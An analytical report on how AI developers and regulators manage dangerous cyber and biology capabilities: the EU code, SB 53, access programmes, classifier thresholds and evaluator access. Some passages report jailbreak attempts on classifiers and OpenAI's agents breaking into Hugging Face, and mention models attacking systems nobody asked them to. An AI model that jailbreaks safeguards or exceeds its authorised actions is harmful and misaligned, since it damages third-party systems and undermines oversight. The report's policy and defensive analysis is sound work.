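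Developers do benefit from signing the code. The European Commission's *General FAQ* on the code says that enforcement for signatories will focus on whether they adhere to it. Companies that don't sign have to explain their own measures, for instance by comparing them with the code's, and may receive more requests for information. The law firm Bristows notes that the Commission may also consider a signature when setting a fine. For general-purpose models, fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

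A signatory can withdraw from the code at any time. The Commission will review the code at least every two years, and each company can choose whether to sign the new version. The code resembles a joint pledge in this respect, but a company that leaves it still has to obey the Act.

Parts of the code are hard to test. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (October 2026) is devoted to interpreting just one of the code's commitments. That commitment requires developers to assign four kinds of responsibility: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance. An inspector could ask for the name of the person in each role, but the commitment also requires a "healthy risk culture", which is much harder to verify.

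The Commission and national authorities began applying more of the AI Act's rules on 2 August 2026, according to EUbusiness' *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements* (2026). By November the Commission was asking OpenAI and Anthropic how many safety incidents they had had and what they had changed in response. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, also describes an open letter in which three civil society groups, joined by researchers and two members of the European Parliament, warned that the most demanding obligations rest on what developers declare about themselves. They wanted the EU to be able to check claims about computing power and test results. The Commission has more power than METR or another outside reviewer, but without that ability it could end up relying on the same company documents.

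### California's SB 53

California's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (SB 53) holds large frontier developers to the frameworks they publish, without setting a standard or endorsing a code. A developer is large if its annual revenue is above $500 million, and a frontier model is one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations.

The framework must describe, among other things, how the developer incorporates national and international standards. This ties the developer only weakly to those standards, because it can describe its approach without being certified. Its own promises bind it more strongly, because California's attorney general can seek a penalty if it breaks them.

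The developer can still change those promises. It must review the framework every year and publish the new text and its reasons within 30 days of any material change. A company could therefore weaken a commitment to pause, as Anthropic did in February 2026, without breaking this law, provided it disclosed the change.

According to the California Legislature's analysis, before passing the bill legislators reduced the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and exempted reasonable statements made in good faith from the ban on misleading ones. They also limited some categories of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm, and let developers report on the risks of internal models confidentially to the state instead of publicly.

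California's first AI safety law did not apply in its first serious test, the break-in by OpenAI's agents, according to Pho's *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (2026). New York and Illinois have since joined California in requiring safety frameworks and incident reports (American Enterprise Institute, *Regulating the Frontier*, 2026), so a company's framework now has legal consequences in all three states.

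### How CVSS became a standard

In the early 2000s, software companies and security firms rated flaws by their own incompatible methods. The National Infrastructure Advisory Council, which advised the US president, developed CVSS to replace them. It released the first version in February 2005 and chose FIRST to maintain it two months later. Few people had reviewed that version beforehand, and companies that tried it soon reported serious problems. A working group at FIRST spent the next two years on a replacement.

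| Version | Date | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | February 2005 | First common method for scoring flaws |
| 2 | June 2007 | Revised definitions and weights after complaints from users |
| 3.0 | June 2015 | Separate ratings for the access an attacker needs and for whether a user must take part |
| 3.1 | June 2019 | Clearer instructions, with no new factors |
| 4.0 | November 2023 | Scores derived from expert comparisons |

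The International Telecommunication Union, a United Nations agency that sets technical standards, adopted version 2 of the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) as a formal recommendation in 2011. CVSS was already widely used by then, and NIST and the payment card industry did more to spread it than the formal adoption did. NIST published scores in its public database of software flaws. The payment card industry used them in its security rules, under which a company generally fails an external scan if it has a flaw scoring 4.0 or higher.

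The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) was widely used, but in 2018 researchers at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute argued that its formula lacked a proper justification and that organisations were treating a measure of severity as a measure of risk. A severe flaw may pose little risk to a company that keeps the affected machine off the internet. FIRST stressed the same distinction in its guide to version 3.1 the following year.

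People also disagree about the scores, and the same person may score a flaw differently a second time. Julia Wunder and colleagues surveyed 196 CVSS users and later asked 59 of them to rate the same flaws again. Of the 59, 68% gave different severity ratings the second time. CVSS had existed for well over a decade by then and had far more detailed instructions than the CJS draft.

To follow the same path, a jailbreak scale would still need:

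- a custodian whose members include more than the developers of the models;
- numbered versions, so that readers know which rules a rating followed;
- a trial in which independent raters score the same jailbreaks before anyone relies on the results;
- a public register that identifies each jailbreak and gives its scores;
- users with the power to insist on it, such as governments, insurers or large customers;
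- formal adoption by a standards body.

The register would be harder to run than NIST's database because a developer may never fully fix a jailbreak. Publishing the details of a software flaw does limited damage once most users have installed the patch, but the register would have to describe what a jailbreak achieves without revealing how it works. Formal adoption is the least urgent item, since CVSS was useful for years without it.

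### Using a standard inside a framework

Voluntary frameworks can also make use of technical standards. Company frameworks and access programmes accept certificates for ISO/IEC 27001, the main international standard for managing information security, as evidence that an organisation protects its systems. To get a certificate, an organisation has to identify threats to its information, choose protections, audit itself and let an outside certifier examine the results.

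Suppose a hospital group applies for access to a restricted model. The developer wants to know whether an intruder could take over a staff account and use the model for attacks. Inspecting the group's security from scratch could take weeks, and the developer would have to repeat the inspection for every applicant. If the group already has a certificate, the developer can rely on the certifier's work.

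The developer still needs to read the certificate carefully, because it may not cover the department that will use the model. The hospital also chose its protections based on its own assessment of the threats, probably with patient records in mind, and may not have considered a foreign intelligence service that wants access to a powerful hacking tool. A sensible access programme would accept the certificate for ordinary security and add its own rules for the model, such as individual accounts and records of use.

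This division of work also seems sensible in general. Good practice in managing passwords, keeping records and running audits changes slowly enough for a standards committee to keep up. Tests for dangerous abilities can become obsolete within months, so they fit better in a framework that refers to the standard for everything else.

### Speed against commitment

The European Commission requested standards to support the AI Act in May 2023, according to the European Ombudsman's *Ombudswoman opens inquiry concerning the development of EU standards for artificial intelligence*. Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy four months later. When CEN and CENELEC adopted EN 18286 in July 2026, version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy had just taken effect.

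A company needs this speed when a model turns out to be more capable than expected. OpenAI went public with its concerns about Astra within a day, and no standards committee could have responded in time. But a company can drop a commitment just as quickly when it becomes expensive. A standard is safer in this respect, since a developer that dislikes a requirement has to persuade the committee to change it or give up its certificate, which customers would notice.

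Slow standards can also delay regulation. The EU postponed the AI Act's obligations for high-risk systems in a law that took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Late standards were one of the official reasons. The Official Journal of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) attributes a heavier compliance burden than expected to late standards and delays in setting up national authorities. The Act will now take full effect only in 2028, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that the Parliament keeps up to date.

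To speed up their work, CEN and CENELEC decided in October 2025 that an AI standard could skip the final vote if the earlier round of comments and voting went well. According to their *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), any comments from that round would then have to wait for the next version. They described the measure as exceptional and temporary. Skipping the vote saves months, but critics of a draft have less chance to get it corrected before companies start using it.

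The results are mixed. EN 18286 seems to have gone through a final vote after all. Its catalogue entry, CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), records that one closed on 11 June 2026, nearly six months before the listed due date. But the cybersecurity draft went out for comment more than eight months late, and the logging draft more than fifteen months late.

The Commission could write its own "common specifications" if the standards bodies fail to deliver suitable texts. It told the Ombudsman that it had no plans to do so yet, though it might fill gaps with guidance. Officials could probably finish sooner than a committee that has to reach consensus, but they would lose some of the industry's expertise and support.

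NIST has tried to speed up the start of the standards process. In 2025 it began a pilot project to write "zero drafts" for standards bodies. These are early texts on subjects such as how to document AI models. A committee that starts with a decent draft can skip months of work, but it still has to collect comments and vote.

ETSI has shown that a voluntary text can become a standard quickly. The British government published a code of practice for the cybersecurity of AI in January 2025. ETSI turned it into a technical specification that spring and into a full European standard about a year after the code's publication. This was quick partly because the code was already written and dealt mostly with established security practice, whereas capability thresholds would be much more contentious.

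The Standards Authority for Frontier AI that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are planning might be faster still, because a few developers that know the models well could agree on rules without waiting for dozens of national bodies. But if those developers could relax the rules whenever they agreed to, the authority would have the main weakness of a joint pledge. To prevent that, it would need outside members with votes and a procedure for changing its rules that the developers could not control.

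## How a restricted access programme works

A developer that relaxes safeguards for trusted defenders has to decide whom to trust and then keep checking that it was right. A certificate such as ISO/IEC 27001 helps the developer assess an applicant's own security, but each developer writes its own rules for the rest. Anthropic runs the Cyber Verification Program for security work, and OpenAI runs Trusted Access for Cyber, now called Daybreak.

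### One model in two forms

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released one model under two names, Claude Fable 5 for everyone and Claude Mythos 5 for a small group of partners in Project Glasswing. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) confirms that both have the same underlying model, so they differ in their safeguards.

Classifiers check requests to Fable 5 and the model's answers for cybersecurity work, biology and chemistry, and distillation (copying a model's abilities by training another model on its answers). If they detect one of these, an older and less capable model (at launch, Claude Opus 4.8) answers instead, and the user gets a notice. According to Anthropic, this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions in early data. In all other sessions, Fable performed practically as well as Mythos. Mythos users approved for security work get answers from the full model on that subject too.

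With this arrangement, Anthropic does not have to train a weaker model for the public. It can also lift the safeguards in one field and leave the others in place, so a biologist can get help designing proteins without also getting help with hacking. Anthropic used the same arrangement in November for Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. On a test of scientific research, Fable scored 74.6% and Mythos 75.3%. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* attributes the gap to tasks where Fable's safeguards intervened.

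The drawback is that a public service now runs on a model that is very capable at hacking. In Anthropic's cyberattack tests before the launch, the classifiers kept Fable from making any progress, but nobody was trying to evade them. In a separate bug bounty, participants spent more than 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a whole class of harmful behaviour. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, made progress towards one in a short initial test. Anthropic aims to make such jailbreaks take so much time and effort that it can catch them before anyone uses them on a large scale.

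### The safety margin

Requests to a model range from clearly harmless to clearly harmful, with ambiguous ones in between, such as asking it to find flaws in a program. The developer has to choose where in this range its classifier starts blocking. Anthropic's classifiers block the ambiguous requests and, as a safety margin, some that are probably harmless.

As a hypothetical example, suppose a classifier screens 10,000 requests about security, 100 of them from attackers. At a lenient setting, it blocks 90 of the attackers' requests and 300 of the defenders'. At a strict setting, it blocks 99 of the attackers' and 2,000 of the defenders'. The strict setting therefore stops nine more attacks but refuses 1,700 more legitimate requests. That would not be justified if the model could only help with minor attacks, but it might be if each attack could shut down a bank.

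According to Anthropic, the jailbreak that Amazon's researchers reported in June unlocked only low-risk work of the kind the margin covers. The company still trained a new classifier, which blocks their technique in more than 99% of cases but also interrupts harmless coding and debugging more often.

In August, Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that many defenders were running into high refusal rates across frontier models. A better classifier helps by separating more of the harmless requests from the harmful ones. Checking who is asking also helps, because it reduces the number of attackers among the users. Suppose the developer has checked everyone behind the 10,000 requests above, and only one of them is still an attacker. At the strict setting, the classifier would refuse about 2,000 defenders to stop at most one attack. It therefore makes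 sense to loosen the classifier for these users, provided that the checks have removed the other 99 attackers.

### From application to removal

The checks happen in sequence, and each addresses a risk that the others do not. The rules in Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* are an example.

Applicants first describe their security work and how they would use the model. Anthropic accepts one application per organisation, and only from an owner or administrator of the organisation's account. This makes it harder for an employee to get access without the employer's knowledge. The description alone is weak evidence, since an attacker can also write a plausible one.

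The identity check comes next. Individuals show a passport or similar document and may have to take a live selfie. Organisations also give their legal name, address and registration number. The check deters people who want to stay anonymous and makes it harder for someone to return under a new name after a ban. It can fail if the documents are stolen or the company is a front, and it doesn't stop a criminal who is willing to use their real name. It can also turn away honest people, for instance when their documents don't match the details on the account.

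An applicant who is a real person may still have no good reason to want an exploit, so the developer asks for evidence of legitimate work. Anthropic prefers evidence that it can check independently, such as an entry in a public registry, and warns that a screenshot or a LinkedIn profile usually isn't enough. But this evidence mostly shows competence and reputation. A professional certificate shows that someone knows how to break into a computer, which a skilled criminal also knows. Requiring a track record also puts newcomers at a disadvantage, because they may do honest work for years before they have one.

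Attackers who cannot pass these checks can try to take over the account of someone who has. The programme therefore has security requirements, including multi-factor authentication, which means signing in with something besides a password. The stricter tiers require a form that resists phishing, in which a victim enters their login details on a fake website. A hardware security key qualifies because it won't respond to the fake site. Anthropic also limits API keys, the long codes that let a program use the model without a person signing in, because a thief who copies one can use the model until it expires. Organisations attest that they have these controls. Anthropic can check some of the settings on its own service, but an organisation could be careless or untruthful about the rest, such as background checks. Good account security also does little to stop misuse by an insider who is authorised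 to sign in.

The developer then assigns the applicant to an access tier, so a team that analyses malicious software doesn't automatically get a model that will attack live systems. Within an organisation, administrators give each group the tier it needs. They can undo much of the benefit by giving everyone the highest available tier to avoid complaints about refusals. If an organisation exceeds the user limit for one of the stricter tiers in Anthropic's developer console, all its workspaces there lose access until it is back within the limit.

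Approved users get looser safeguards only for cybersecurity. The biology safeguards remain, and classifiers still sometimes block work that the user's tier allows. Looser safeguards also increase the risk that the model will do something harmful regardless of the user's intentions, such as leaving the test environment and attacking a system that nobody asked it to attack. OpenAI, whose agents broke into Hugging Face in July, advises approved users to run security work in isolated environments and to have risky actions reviewed before the model carries them out.

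Monitoring is meant to catch people who passed the checks and then misused the model. Anthropic normally keeps requests and answers for 30 days, during which automated systems flag suspicious ones and people review the flags. Amazon's cloud service, Bedrock, doesn't yet support human review, so Anthropic offers the programme there only to organisations that have an exemption from data retention. An exempt organisation can use the models internally without Anthropic storing its data, which protects confidential code but leaves reviewers less to examine. Anthropic is working on a compromise in which customers store the data themselves and automated monitoring still runs on it.

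Even with complete records, a reviewer may be unable to tell an authorised test from a real attack, because the requests can be identical. Someone could also have the model write an exploit for a test server and then use it against another machine, where Anthropic would not see the attack.

Finally, the developer can remove users. Anthropic may review, narrow or withdraw access at any time and at its sole discretion if it sees activity that violates its policies. Removal stops further misuse, but the user keeps any exploit the model has already written. A developer can also remove the wrong people, as OpenAI did in August.

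### The three tiers of the Cyber Verification Program

Until October 2026, Anthropic's programme had one tier of access and covered only its Opus and Sonnet models. It now has three tiers and also covers Mythos models. Two of the tiers are for offensive work, including red teaming, which means attacking an organisation with its permission to find its weaknesses.

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
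|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Incident response, malware analysis, detecting attacks, checking reported flaws | Authorised penetration testing, exploit development, building attack tools | Authorised attack tests on critical systems such as power grids and interbank transfers; research on the most severe techniques |
| Who may apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations only | Organisations only |
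| User limit | None by default; an individual's approval covers that person only | 75 | 25 |
| Evidence | Identity check and a description of the security work | Also proof of professional testing, such as an accreditation, certified staff or a redacted test report | Authority to test such systems, and a list of tasks that Red Team Access doesn't allow |
| Security controls | Multi-factor authentication; API keys replaced at least every seven days | Phishing-resistant authentication, weekly key replacement, company accounts and devices, control of outbound network traffic, background checks | The Red Team controls, plus single sign-on and managed devices with malware protection |
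| Target review time | Two days | Two weeks, but currently longer because of high demand | None |

The requirements become stricter as the permitted work becomes more dangerous, which seems right. Defense Access has the lightest checks, but it too will require phishing-resistant authentication from 15 December 2026 and will no longer allow long-lived API keys.

Specialized Access is for the few teams that attack critical systems to test them, and Anthropic reviews their applications together with the US government. A company that runs a power grid doesn't qualify just because the grid is important. Most such companies mainly need to find intruders and repair flaws, and Anthropic directs them to Defense Access.

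User limits reduce the number of accounts an attacker could steal and the number of insiders who could misuse the model. But one person can run many AI agents at once, so limiting a team to 25 people restricts how much it can do with the model far less than it restricts the number of users.

Anthropic prohibits some activities in every tier:

- mass destruction of data or devices
- denial-of-service attacks, which overwhelm a system so that others can't use it
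- damage in the physical world
- extortion
- election interference
- any request with stated malicious intent

Some of these banned uses have legitimate counterparts. A bank might want to test whether its website would survive a denial-of-service attack, but no tier allows it to use Claude to launch one. The ban on stated malicious intent will catch only attackers careless enough to mention a motive, which makes the earlier checks on the person more important.

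### A small testing firm applies

Larkfield Security is a hypothetical firm with five employees, four of whom break into clients' systems with permission. It wants Claude to help write exploits, so it needs Red Team Access.

Larkfield uses Claude through a Team plan, which qualifies only for Defense Access, so it first has to open an account on an Enterprise plan or in the developer console. The founder should register with a company email address, because Red Team Access requires company accounts and nobody can change the address later. She then applies as a business, giving the firm's registration details and proof of her identity.

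A security firm can prove that it does professional testing with any one of the following in its own name: a testing accreditation, full membership of FIRST, the authority to assign numbers in CVE (the public catalogue of known software flaws), or a recent CVE credit for discovering a flaw. Larkfield has none of these. One of its testers found a flaw last year, but the credit is in her name.

Anthropic has another route for smaller firms, which requires all of the following:

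- a business registration that is at least a year old
- public information about the firm's testing services
- at least two testers with offensive security certifications
- a redacted contract, test report or client reference from the past 12 months

Larkfield registered three years ago, describes its services on its website and has two certified testers. It uploads a recent report with the client's name removed. If it had only one certified tester, it would not meet the conditions, however good its work was.

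The firm also has to attest to the security controls. Larkfield has been letting its testers work on their own laptops, so it buys company machines, restricts which outside systems they can connect to, and runs background checks on everyone. These costs are substantial for a firm of five people, though they would be minor for a bank.

Larkfield already qualifies for Defense Access, so Anthropic grants it that tier while reviewing the rest of its application. Anthropic aims to review applications for Red Team Access within two weeks, but reviews are taking longer. Once approved, Larkfield can use the model on its own code and systems, and for bug bounties that it enters independently.

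Larkfield still can't use the model for clients, who provide all of its income. That is external use, which needs separate approval from Anthropic for each service or product. Larkfield can apply only after its first approval, and it can't edit or withdraw the form after submitting it. It chooses the category "managed service", explains how the service runs and what clients receive, and names a security contact and the company officer who signs off. Anthropic's target for this second approval is about a week, so the whole process takes at least three weeks if Anthropic meets both targets. Using the model for a client before then would violate the terms and could get Larkfield removed from the programme.

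In a managed service, Larkfield's staff run the model, review its work and give the client a finished report. The client never sends the model a request or sees its raw output. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) explains that the risk is greatest when a user has direct access to a model and can steer it towards harmful uses. Someone who receives only a security alert or a fix for a flaw has much less opportunity to do so.

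The same reasoning determines what else Larkfield could sell. It could apply to offer a defensive product that runs Claude in the background, as long as the product keeps data for monitoring and customers can't direct the model or see its raw output. It couldn't offer a chatbot that lets customers prompt the model for exploits, because Anthropic doesn't yet accept applications for such products.

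Anthropic has evidence that Larkfield is a genuine testing firm, but the evidence doesn't show whether a particular client owns the server that Larkfield is about to attack. Anthropic has to rely on Larkfield to check this, so some risk remains.

### OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber

In May 2026 OpenAI offered three levels of access. Anyone could use GPT-5.5 with its standard safeguards. Verified defenders could use the same model with fewer refusals. A smaller group could use a limited preview of GPT-5.5-Cyber, a version trained to be more permissive.

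OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) illustrates the levels with a known flaw in React, a widely used tool for building websites. When a user asked for a working exploit, standard GPT-5.5 refused and offered safer help, such as a program that checks for vulnerable versions. With trusted access, the model wrote the exploit and a vulnerable test server to try it on. It refused to run the exploit against a live website, but GPT-5.5-Cyber agreed to.

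On 10 August OpenAI reorganised the programme into two tiers above standard access. Daybreak Blue is for most defenders. Daybreak Red is for authorised attack testing and includes a new model, GPT-5.6-Cyber. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports how often its models completed advanced requests, such as bypassing a login or chaining several exploits together.

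| Model and access | Advanced requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, standard | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

Blue makes almost no difference here because OpenAI's safeguards have two layers. Blue removes the outer system that screens requests about cybersecurity, but the model's training still leads it to refuse the riskiest ones. OpenAI trained a separate model to change that. The test consisted entirely of these riskiest requests, so it doesn't measure how much Blue helps with everyday defence. It also counts completed requests without measuring the quality of the work. On another OpenAI test, which involved finding flaws and writing reports about them, GPT-5.6-Cyber did worse than the general model, partly because its reports were sometimes shorter and less detailed.

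By November, Blue users had to choose between the newest models with standard safeguards and several older ones that refused fewer requests. OpenAI reserved looser safeguards on Astra and GPT-6.2 for Red users, though it said it was working on extending Astra's to Blue. GPT-6 Cyber required another approval on top of Red.

OpenAI's rules otherwise resemble Anthropic's. Individuals can apply for Blue but not for Red, although a few have Red as an exception. They need a paid plan, an identity check and a physical security key. OpenAI moved the deadline for the key from 1 September to 1 October. Approved users may test only systems that they own or have explicit permission to test, and they can't use the ordinary programme to serve customers. A firm like Larkfield would need a separate partner programme, which lets approved partners use the models in what OpenAI calls "security products, managed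 services, and customer engagements".

### Starting small or starting wide

Anthropic gave about 50 partners access to Mythos Preview in April 2026, according to its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), and only later let individuals apply for Mythos models. OpenAI, by contrast, opened its programme to individual defenders early on and wanted to reach as many of them as it could verify.

Anthropic wanted to give the organisations behind the world's most critical software a head start on attackers. A small group was enough, since one fix to a popular operating system protects everyone who installs it. Limiting access also gave Anthropic time to build classifiers for a public version.

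OpenAI also worried about time, but it concluded that its models should reach "trusted defenders everywhere" first, because it expected attackers to use AI at great speed and scale, including in fully autonomous attacks. It pointed out that many kinds of organisations protect the systems people rely on, including small teams with nobody on duty when a flaw becomes public on a Friday night. The makers of an operating system can't help much if a small charity has misconfigured its own server.

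Both arguments are reasonable, and the models explain part of the difference. In May, OpenAI didn't expect GPT-5.5-Cyber to be much more capable than the publicly available GPT-5.5, so a person approved by mistake mostly got fewer refusals. Anthropic's model had hacking abilities the public couldn't get anywhere else, so each wrong approval could have done more damage.

Their programmes have since become more alike. Anthropic now accepts independent researchers and volunteers who maintain open-source software, while OpenAI keeps its most permissive models for approved organisations. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) pointed out that access to models has become a competitive advantage in the security industry, and that AI companies help decide who has it. A testing firm that waits a month for approval may lose clients to a less skilled firm that was approved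 in a week.

### When OpenAI removed approved users

On 19 August 2026, people who had passed OpenAI's checks began to report that they had lost access to Daybreak Blue. In *Trusted Access for Cyber disappeared from my account*, a discussion on OpenAI's forum, one user said they completed verification on 11 August and lost access eight days later without having changed anything. Others said they had received no warning.

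OpenAI confirmed that it had withdrawn approval from the affected individual accounts after correcting a technical issue in its verification process. "This was our error, and we're sorry for the disruption," it wrote. It emailed those users and asked them to reapply under its current requirements, but didn't guarantee that they would regain access.

Some of their new applications failed. One user in *Daybreak Blue/TAC access lost due to confirmed technical issue* (2026) had been a member for more than a month, reapplied as instructed, and learned that the account was ineligible. Support staff told this user that they couldn't restore the earlier approval or change the new result. Another user reported being rejected three times, and then the page blocked further attempts. According to OpenAI's help page at the time, verification didn't support retries or appeals, and support staff couldn't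 explain a particular result.

OpenAI didn't publish the number of people affected or describe the fault. If the faulty process had let people through without a proper check, it was sensible to check them again, and some of the rejections may have been correct. But it would have been fairer to warn people first and have a person review any previously approved user who failed. Anthropic lets rejected applicants apply again after seven days, so they at least have a chance to correct a mistake. The lack of an appeal matters most to individuals, who have no account manager to call. A defender who loses access to a model halfway through an investigation may not be able to wait to get it back.

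### Biology

Biology has the same dual-use problem. Researchers developing a live vaccine have to grow the pathogen it protects against, and scientists developed the blood pressure drug captopril from toxic components of snake venom. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology requests blocked, because it considered the possible harm catastrophic and didn't want to delay the model for everyone else.

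In August Anthropic narrowed the safety margin by rewriting the classifier's rules with expert advice, describing harmless uses in more detail and retraining it. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that about 85% fewer biology requests went to a weaker model in its tests. People could now ask Fable to explain a lab result or help with clinical work, but it still didn't answer professional questions about virology, toxicology or the design of molecules.

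Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program gives verified professionals access to Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models with looser biology safeguards. Approval doesn't carry over between this programme and the one for cybersecurity, so a hospital that wants to defend its network and design new drugs would need both.

### Access for outside evaluators

People who test models for dangerous abilities need deeper access than defenders, who want the model to complete a task. Evaluators want to find out the worst that the model could do, and safeguards can hide it. If a model refuses to help with an attack, the evaluator learns that the refusal works but not whether the model would be capable of the attack without it.

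The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires developers to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access but doesn't define that term precisely. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues propose three levels of access in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026).

| Level | Access to the model | Information about the model | When it might be suitable |
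|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box: sending requests and reading the outputs | Minimal | A minor update, or a new model with low systemic risk |
| AL2 | Grey-box: a limited view of the inside, such as the probabilities the model gives to possible next words | Substantial | A significant jump in capabilities |
| AL3 | White-box: a full view of the model's internal activity, and the ability to train it further | Comprehensive | A step change in capabilities, or a release that depends on the results |

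Black-box access can still be useful if the developer switches off its classifiers or supplies a version of the model that doesn't refuse. Grey-box access makes measurements more precise. With white-box access, evaluators can train the model further on a dangerous task and see whether it has abilities that ordinary prompting didn't reveal. Evaluators also benefit from knowing what the company has already tested, because they can then look for what it missed.

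Evaluators also need time. Some have had no access before release, while others have had more than 20 working days. Charnock and colleagues mention that the UK AI Security Institute and Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception and other misbehaviour, had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. That leaves little time to design new tests or repeat one that went wrong.

Deeper access brings risks. An evaluator with an unrestricted model could use it in a cyberattack, and one who sees the model's output probabilities could work out secret details of its design. Evaluators who work for several developers might also accidentally pass on what they learn. Charnock and colleagues think developers can probably manage these risks with familiar measures, including temporary accounts, records of everything an evaluator does, and confidentiality agreements. A developer can also let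 evaluators study the inside of a model through a controlled connection without giving them a copy of its weights.

Under a voluntary arrangement, the developer decides how much access to allow. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (4 December 2026) reported Apollo's complaint about a four-month pilot meant to examine whether OpenAI's models might act against their users and whether safeguards would detect it. Apollo said OpenAI had narrowed access so much that the evaluators might be unable to answer either question.

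## Widening access: choosing, securing and supporting more organisations

Anthropic started Project Glasswing with about 50 partners in April 2026. Two months later, it expected that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers would probably need the most advanced cyber capabilities. A developer can get to know 50 partners, but to serve thousands it has to decide who gets access first, give powerful tools to people it has never dealt with, and rely on someone having time to repair the flaws those people find.

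### How Project Glasswing grew

| Date in 2026 | Who gained access | What else Anthropic offered or changed |
|---|---|---|
| 7 April | 11 launch partners and more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software | Up to $100 million in usage credits and $4 million in donations |
| 2 June | About 150 more organisations, based in over 15 countries | Its scanning tools, on request, for trusted security teams |
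| 21 August | Business customers, who could have Mythos 5 scan their code but could not prompt it directly | $35 million in credits for open-source security |
| 6 October | Verified security professionals, in three access tiers | A move to the strictest tier for existing Glasswing members |

Open-source software is code that anyone may read and reuse, and volunteers maintain much of it. Of the $4 million in donations, $2.5 million went through the Linux Foundation to two open-source security groups, Alpha-Omega and the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF). The other $1.5 million went to the Apache Software Foundation. Anthropic also offered $100 million in credits, but these pay only for the use of Claude, so a project can't use them to hire a programmer.

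By 22 May, Anthropic and its partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, and most partners had each found hundreds in their own software. Cloudflare, which runs network services for websites, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found using Claude Opus 4.6 in an earlier version. One release from the security company Palo Alto Networks had over five times the usual number of patches.

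These counts come from companies that want the programme to look successful, and Anthropic didn't explain how the partners rated severity. The evidence is better for the flaws that Anthropic itself found in open-source software. Outside security firms, and in a few cases Anthropic, assessed 1,752 of these flaws that Mythos Preview had rated high or critical. About 91% were real, but only 62% were high or critical. The model therefore seems good at finding real flaws but prone to overrating their severity.

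The October change also affected how organisations qualify. The first partners qualified because of the software they were responsible for, while most newer applicants have to show what security work they do.

### Who comes first

Anthropic at first chose organisations whose software many others depend on, so that each repair would protect many people. In June the company estimated that a major attack on most of its partners could affect more than 100 million people.

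The rule left gaps in the first group, which included few power, water, healthcare, communications and hardware companies. Anthropic added more of them in June. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, also received access. But ERP Today's *Anthropic Expands Project Glasswing into Critical Infrastructure* notes that Anthropic didn't identify the new partners or their countries. Outsiders therefore can't check how well the choices fit the rule or see whom Anthropic turned away.

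Private selection also favours applicants with good connections. Axios reported that organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview. Large banks have staff who can do that, and some got access early. JPMorganChase was a Glasswing launch partner, and *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (OpenAI, 2026) lists US Bank among the first members of OpenAI's programme. The benefits go beyond repairing software, as one Glasswing bank used Mythos Preview to help detect and stop a fraudulent transfer of $1.5 million. Community banks face the same kind of fraud but have no staff to lobby for access.

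A developer with time to review one more applicant could compare how many people each would protect and how much difference access would make. In a hypothetical case, 100 million people depend on a software maker's product, and access lowers its yearly chance of a disastrous attack by 0.1 percentage points. That spares 100,000 people a year on average. A water utility serves 200,000 people, so even a reduction of 20 percentage points would spare only 40,000, and the software maker should go first. But if the software maker already has a similar model from another developer, a second one might lower its risk by only 0.01 percentage points. That would spare 10,000 people, so the utility should go first.

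Starting with the makers of popular software was reasonable, but it becomes less so as those companies acquire other good tools. OpenAI has moved further towards defenders with few resources. In September it committed $1 billion to subsidised access, training, technical support and partnerships, most of it meant for use within six months. OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026) gives priority to water and electricity operators, state and local governments, community and regional banks, nonprofits and open-source maintainers, starting in the United States. About 2,000 organisations and workspaces had approval by then. The $1 billion is hard to compare with a cash grant because OpenAI sets the price of the access it subsidises.

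The weakest organisations may need basic security more than access to a frontier model. A critic quoted by CPO Magazine wanted the basics paid for before public money went into "putting AI on top of insecure infrastructure". These included taking PLCs (the small computers that control pumps and valves) off the public internet, keeping backups, and making somebody responsible for security. This is a good objection to giving a utility model access without any other support, because a utility doesn't need a frontier model to discover that anyone on the internet can reach a pump's controls.

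A model can help a small team work through old code and badly configured systems if somebody shows the team how. For a utility with one IT employee, that training may well be more useful than the model itself. After attacks on American water systems, OpenAI offered the affected states and utilities up to $1 million in credits, plus technical help. OpenAI says teams used this support to check configurations and develop patches without interrupting the water supply. It has also begun a pilot that combines access with training, run with the Multi-State Information Sharing and Analysis Center, which supports thousands of public bodies.

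### Every partner is another place to leak

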